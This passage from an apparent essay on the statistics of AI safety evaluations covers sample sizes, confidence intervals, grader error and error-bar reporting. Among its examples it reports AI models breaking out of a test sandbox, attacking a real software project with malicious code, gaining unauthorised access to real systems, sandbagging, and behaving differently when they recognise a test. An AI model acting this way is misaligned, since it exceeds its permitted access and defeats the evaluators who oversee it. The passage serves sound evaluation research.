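Recognition of the test is harder to dismiss. According to cheema, audits linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's. If the same shares applied in the sandbox and neither model ever broke out when this happened, the breakout rates in the remaining scenarios would be 3.1/0.57 = 5.4% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3/0.64 = 5.2% for Opus 5.5. The assumption is extreme, but it shows how easily a modest difference in awareness can reverse a close comparison. The evidence therefore supports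 the claim that Mythos 5.2 left this weakened sandbox much less often than Mythos 5 did, but it doesn't show how much less often Mythos 5.2 would do so in real use.

A test that is large enough to certify one model can be too small to compare two. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur calculated that detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 4,670 prompts per model. AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect that drop only 23% of the time. But if a model gives no harmful responses to the same 520 prompts, that is enough to rule out a 1% rate.

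### When harm in use has to stay below a limit

A developer who claims that harm is below a threshold needs the upper end of the interval, not just the estimate, to be below it. Suppose the limit is 10 harmful responses per 100,000, and people confirm 8 in a random sample of 100,000 real responses. The estimate is under the limit, but the 95% upper bound is 14.4. With 80 in a million responses, the estimate is the same, but the bound falls to 9.6 per 100,000, which is under the limit.

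The bound rises if the grader misses harmful responses or if the responses are related, just as it does for a clean test result. If the grader catches only 80% of harmful responses, the bound is 12 per 100,000, and the claim fails again.

Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions for Mythos 5.1. Because the data come from actual use, the claim avoids the largest problem with test prompts. But it covers only the traffic Anthropic monitored and the actions its monitoring could detect.

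### One attack and the frequency of attacks

During the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project by submitting malicious code. This one event shows that the model can do so when it has internet access and no cyber safeguards, regardless of how the institute chose its prompts or how often the model behaved well in other runs.

The grader still matters because a grading error could record an event that didn't happen. Kaur shows that if a procedure would produce a false finding with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1/ε. When people can read the transcript and inspect the code, ε is very small.

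Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs (21%). If the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate is 11% to 35%. That interval applies to repetitions of this capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which it no longer does as standard, and had run the model without the safeguards that general-release models carry. The 21% rate therefore can't be applied to ordinary users of a released model.

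A single failure can be evidence that the failure rate is low. Suppose exactly one of AdvBench's 520 prompts gets a harmful response. That result shows the model can give one, but it is about seven times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, because a 1% rate would produce about five harmful responses on average.

Incident searches find events but don't provide a usable denominator to calculate a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds, used Claude to review the 9.2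 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

Dividing three by 141,000 gives one incident in 47,000 transcripts, while dividing four by 481 million gives one in 120 million. Neither figure is the probability that a model will attack when it has the chance, because nobody has counted how often models had the chance. All four cases came from tests by one outside partner, in which a configuration error connected the model to the internet after it had been told there was no connection. A different partner might not have made this error, so the incidents are closer to one independent observation than to four.

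### Why a failed attempt is mainly a problem of bias

A claim that a model cannot do something usually rests on failed attempts. Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, can fall short because the instructions are poor, the model lacks a tool, runs out of time or refuses, or the grader overlooks a success. A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. All of these make the model look less capable than it is, so averaging over more attempts doesn't cancel them out.

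Suppose a model would complete a dangerous task 60% of the time with a good scaffold but never with the one the evaluators built. After 10,000 failed runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the success rate. That bound applies only to the evaluators' scaffold, and the success rate with the good scaffold is 2,000 times higher.

Evaluators can test the procedure by running it on a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability, and reporting how often it succeeds. If the procedure fails on that model too, its failure on the new model is only weak evidence that the new model lacks the ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely construct these reference models but almost never publish the success rate. Evaluators can also remove refusals by testing a version of the model with less safety training, as Anthropic did for simulated influence campaigns (*System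 Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, 2026).

A positive control that tries its best can't show how the procedure would work on a model that is hiding an ability. Let h be the probability that a capable model recognises the tests and underperforms on all of them, and let q be the chance that one attempt succeeds otherwise. Then

probability that a capable model fails n attempts = h + (1 − h)(1 − q)ⁿ

With h = 5% and q = 90%, a capable model has a 14.5% chance of failing one attempt and a 5.1% chance of failing three in a row. More attempts can't bring this chance below 5%. A model without the ability always fails, so any number of failures can reduce the odds that the model is capable by at most a factor of 20. If h is 20%, the limit is a factor of 5. Kaur makes the same argument in terms of information, saying that when one decision by the model affects every test, the tests together can reveal no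 more than that decision does. Lowering h takes different evidence, such as the model's internal states or its behaviour in real use.

Developers and testers already word some of these claims as judgements. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, wrote that it was uncertain but thought Mythos 5.2 unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. METR based its observations on access through Anthropic's API and on information from the company, including a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It dated them to September 23 and noted that a later assessment drew on much more internal information. Those details are more useful to a reader than a confidence interval could be, because METR's main uncertainty isn't about which tasks it sampled.

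Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists among its limitations that those capabilities may be stronger than the company believes, that they could change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. More prompts would not expose these biases, so naming them is right.

A claim that a model lacks an ability is stronger when evaluators can point to specific weaknesses. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had ruled out an earlier one. Observed errors of judgement are better evidence than a lack of success, though they too could reflect poor elicitation. The evaluator also has to say beforehand what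 would count as having the ability. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 was below the same threshold, but complained that the company hadn't made clear what result would have crossed it.

### Crediting a training method

The drop from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test is between two finished models that differ in many ways. To attribute it to a particular training method, researchers would need several training runs with the method and several without it, as in the earlier calculation for training seeds.

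A grader's scores are especially suspect when developers have used that grader to train the model, because the model may learn to produce whatever the grader labels safe, including harmful responses that the grader tends to miss. Scores from a second grader that was not used in training can show whether the model's responses have become safer.

### Novices in a laboratory

A claim about whether a model helps people cause harm must cover variation between people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

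Each participant may send a model hundreds of messages, but those messages and the replies all contribute to one outcome for that participant, so the effective sample size is at most 153. Prompts and generations get a dash in the table because the differences between participants already include their effects.

A trial of this size can miss an important effect. Suppose half the participants had a model's help and 5% of the others completed the tasks. The standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 points. If the model doubled the completion rate to 10%, the trial would have only about a 22% chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 430 people in each group. A result of no significant difference therefore doesn't establish that the model gives no meaningful help. That claim requires a confidence interval that excludes every effect large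 enough to matter.

The trial's fixed conditions also limit what it shows today. It used models from mid-2025, and models in December 2026 are far more capable. Its participants were not trying to build a weapon, and people who are might persist longer or have relevant training. More participants would narrow the interval but would not change either condition.

Anthropic's biology exercises for Mythos 5.2 covered a newer model but with fewer people. Mowshowitz quotes the results for two scenarios with 16 participants each. In one, which concerned viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The Wilson interval for that share runs from 57% to 93%, and since some participants worked in teams, their answers may not be independent. More importantly, the figure records participants' opinions about what they could have done without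 the model, whereas a control group would measure it. Graders also estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

### What published error bars cover

Many published intervals support only the narrowest claim in the table. Messing found that MLE-bench and PaperBench, which test AI agents on research and engineering tasks, reported the variation between reruns of the same tasks, while SWE-bench and Tau-bench reported no interval. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, which Messing also quotes, OpenAI calculated intervals by resampling a model's attempts at each problem and warned that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

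The warning is correct for any claim that extends beyond the problems tested. Messing advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

Reports also often fail to say what their error bars represent. Ian Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that Scale AI reported its averages plus or minus an unexplained number. Anthropic described some error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" but didn't say whether they were standard errors or confidence intervals. That description does show that the problems were held fixed, since the resampling was done within them.

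Most of the labelled error bars Arawjo found showed one standard error either side of the estimate, which covers the target only about 68% of the time. When two such bars just touch, the p-value for a difference between independent results is about 0.16, compared with about 0.006 when two 95% intervals just touch. Readers who don't know which kind of bar a chart shows can't interpret a gap between two bars. For the company, a bar of one standard error based on reruns would extend 0.9 points from the estimate, while the 95% interval that includes variation from prompts, graders and wordings extends 7.9 points.

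Messing reanalysed the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents perform through a computer's command line. The data included 22,198 runs of 17 models in six scaffolds. The published intervals, based on reruns, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

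Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant, so overlap is not a proper test of a difference. But the size of the scaffold effect supports Messing's conclusion. He estimated that the interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If two models are compared on one scaffold, this interaction alone gives their difference a standard error of √2 × 3.5 = 4.9 points, or a 95% interval of about ±9.7. As with the agent leaderboards discussed earlier, only readers who will use another scaffold need to allow for this.

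In a preliminary review of nine public safety disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. Without these counts, outsiders can't calculate even the usual confidence interval. None of the disclosures reported how strongly related trials were correlated.

Recent system cards mention uncertainty, but not always in a form readers can use. In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic described the model's election integrity results as slightly lower than Opus 5's but "within the margin of error". If that margin covers only variation between reruns, the difference is probably noise even on the same questions. If it also covers the choice of questions, the drop could be real on the questions tested but too small to show that the model would do worse on others.

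US guidance is moving towards clearer statements about which sources of variance a result covers. NIST's AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, covers both statistical analysis and how to qualify claims. According to Princeton University's comment on the initial draft, the draft identifies the randomness of responses and the choice of test items as two sources of variation that add together. It also acknowledges that an analysis may leave out factors such as prompt format and the task environment. This fits the rule of including each source or stating that it was left out, but the draft concentrates on tests of capability. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to recommend repeated runs and the reporting of worst-case results as well as averages.

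### The cost of covering every source

Developers can reasonably object that they lack the time and money for all this. A new model may be weeks from release, and varying prompts, graders, rubrics and repeats together multiplies the number of runs. Money spent on a better error bar for one test also can't be spent on another test that might find a danger nobody had looked for.

The objection is weakest for graders and wordings. Relabelling stored responses is cheap, as Messing's $12 safety pilot showed. A pilot can also save money by showing which runs to drop. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Messing compared designs with equal budgets. A design based on a 30-question pilot spent the budget on new questions first and then on new wordings. Asking each question three times instead produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. The gain was smaller on the safety benchmark, where trading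 some prompts for more graders at the same cost reduced the standard error by 9%.

Someone still has to read the pilot's output. One of Messing's five wordings for MMLU omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. He excluded that wording, and the remaining four accounted for 2.7% of the variance. Scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the figure to 70%, and an evaluator who accepted it would have used the budget to average over wordings instead of fixing the faulty one.

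The objection is much stronger for long agent tasks, human trials and repeated training runs, where each new observation is expensive. Here the evaluator can include the affordable sources and name the others as fixed. For the company, that statement might read:

> The harmful-response rate is 20% (95% interval: 12% to 28%) for similar prompts, other competent graders and equivalent wordings of our rubric. We held fixed our definition of harm, the English language, single messages without tools, the default temperature and the model version. We did not measure how the model's recognition of the test affected the result.

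Kaur proposes a longer template with 22 fields for tests that find no harm, and writes that laboratories already have the data to complete it. They do have the counts, the number of generations per prompt and the unit of analysis, but they are less likely to know how often a procedure would find harm in an acceptable model, which Kaur concedes is hard to estimate. A developer short of time should start with the counts, since reporting them takes no extra work and lets others calculate the rest.

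If a company states that it held its prompts, grader, rubric and setting fixed, its claim may be accurate for that test but still give a regulator almost no information for a release decision. For that decision, it is worth collecting evidence from real use and measuring the rate of missed harm first, even if the company then has to leave some rubric wordings untested.
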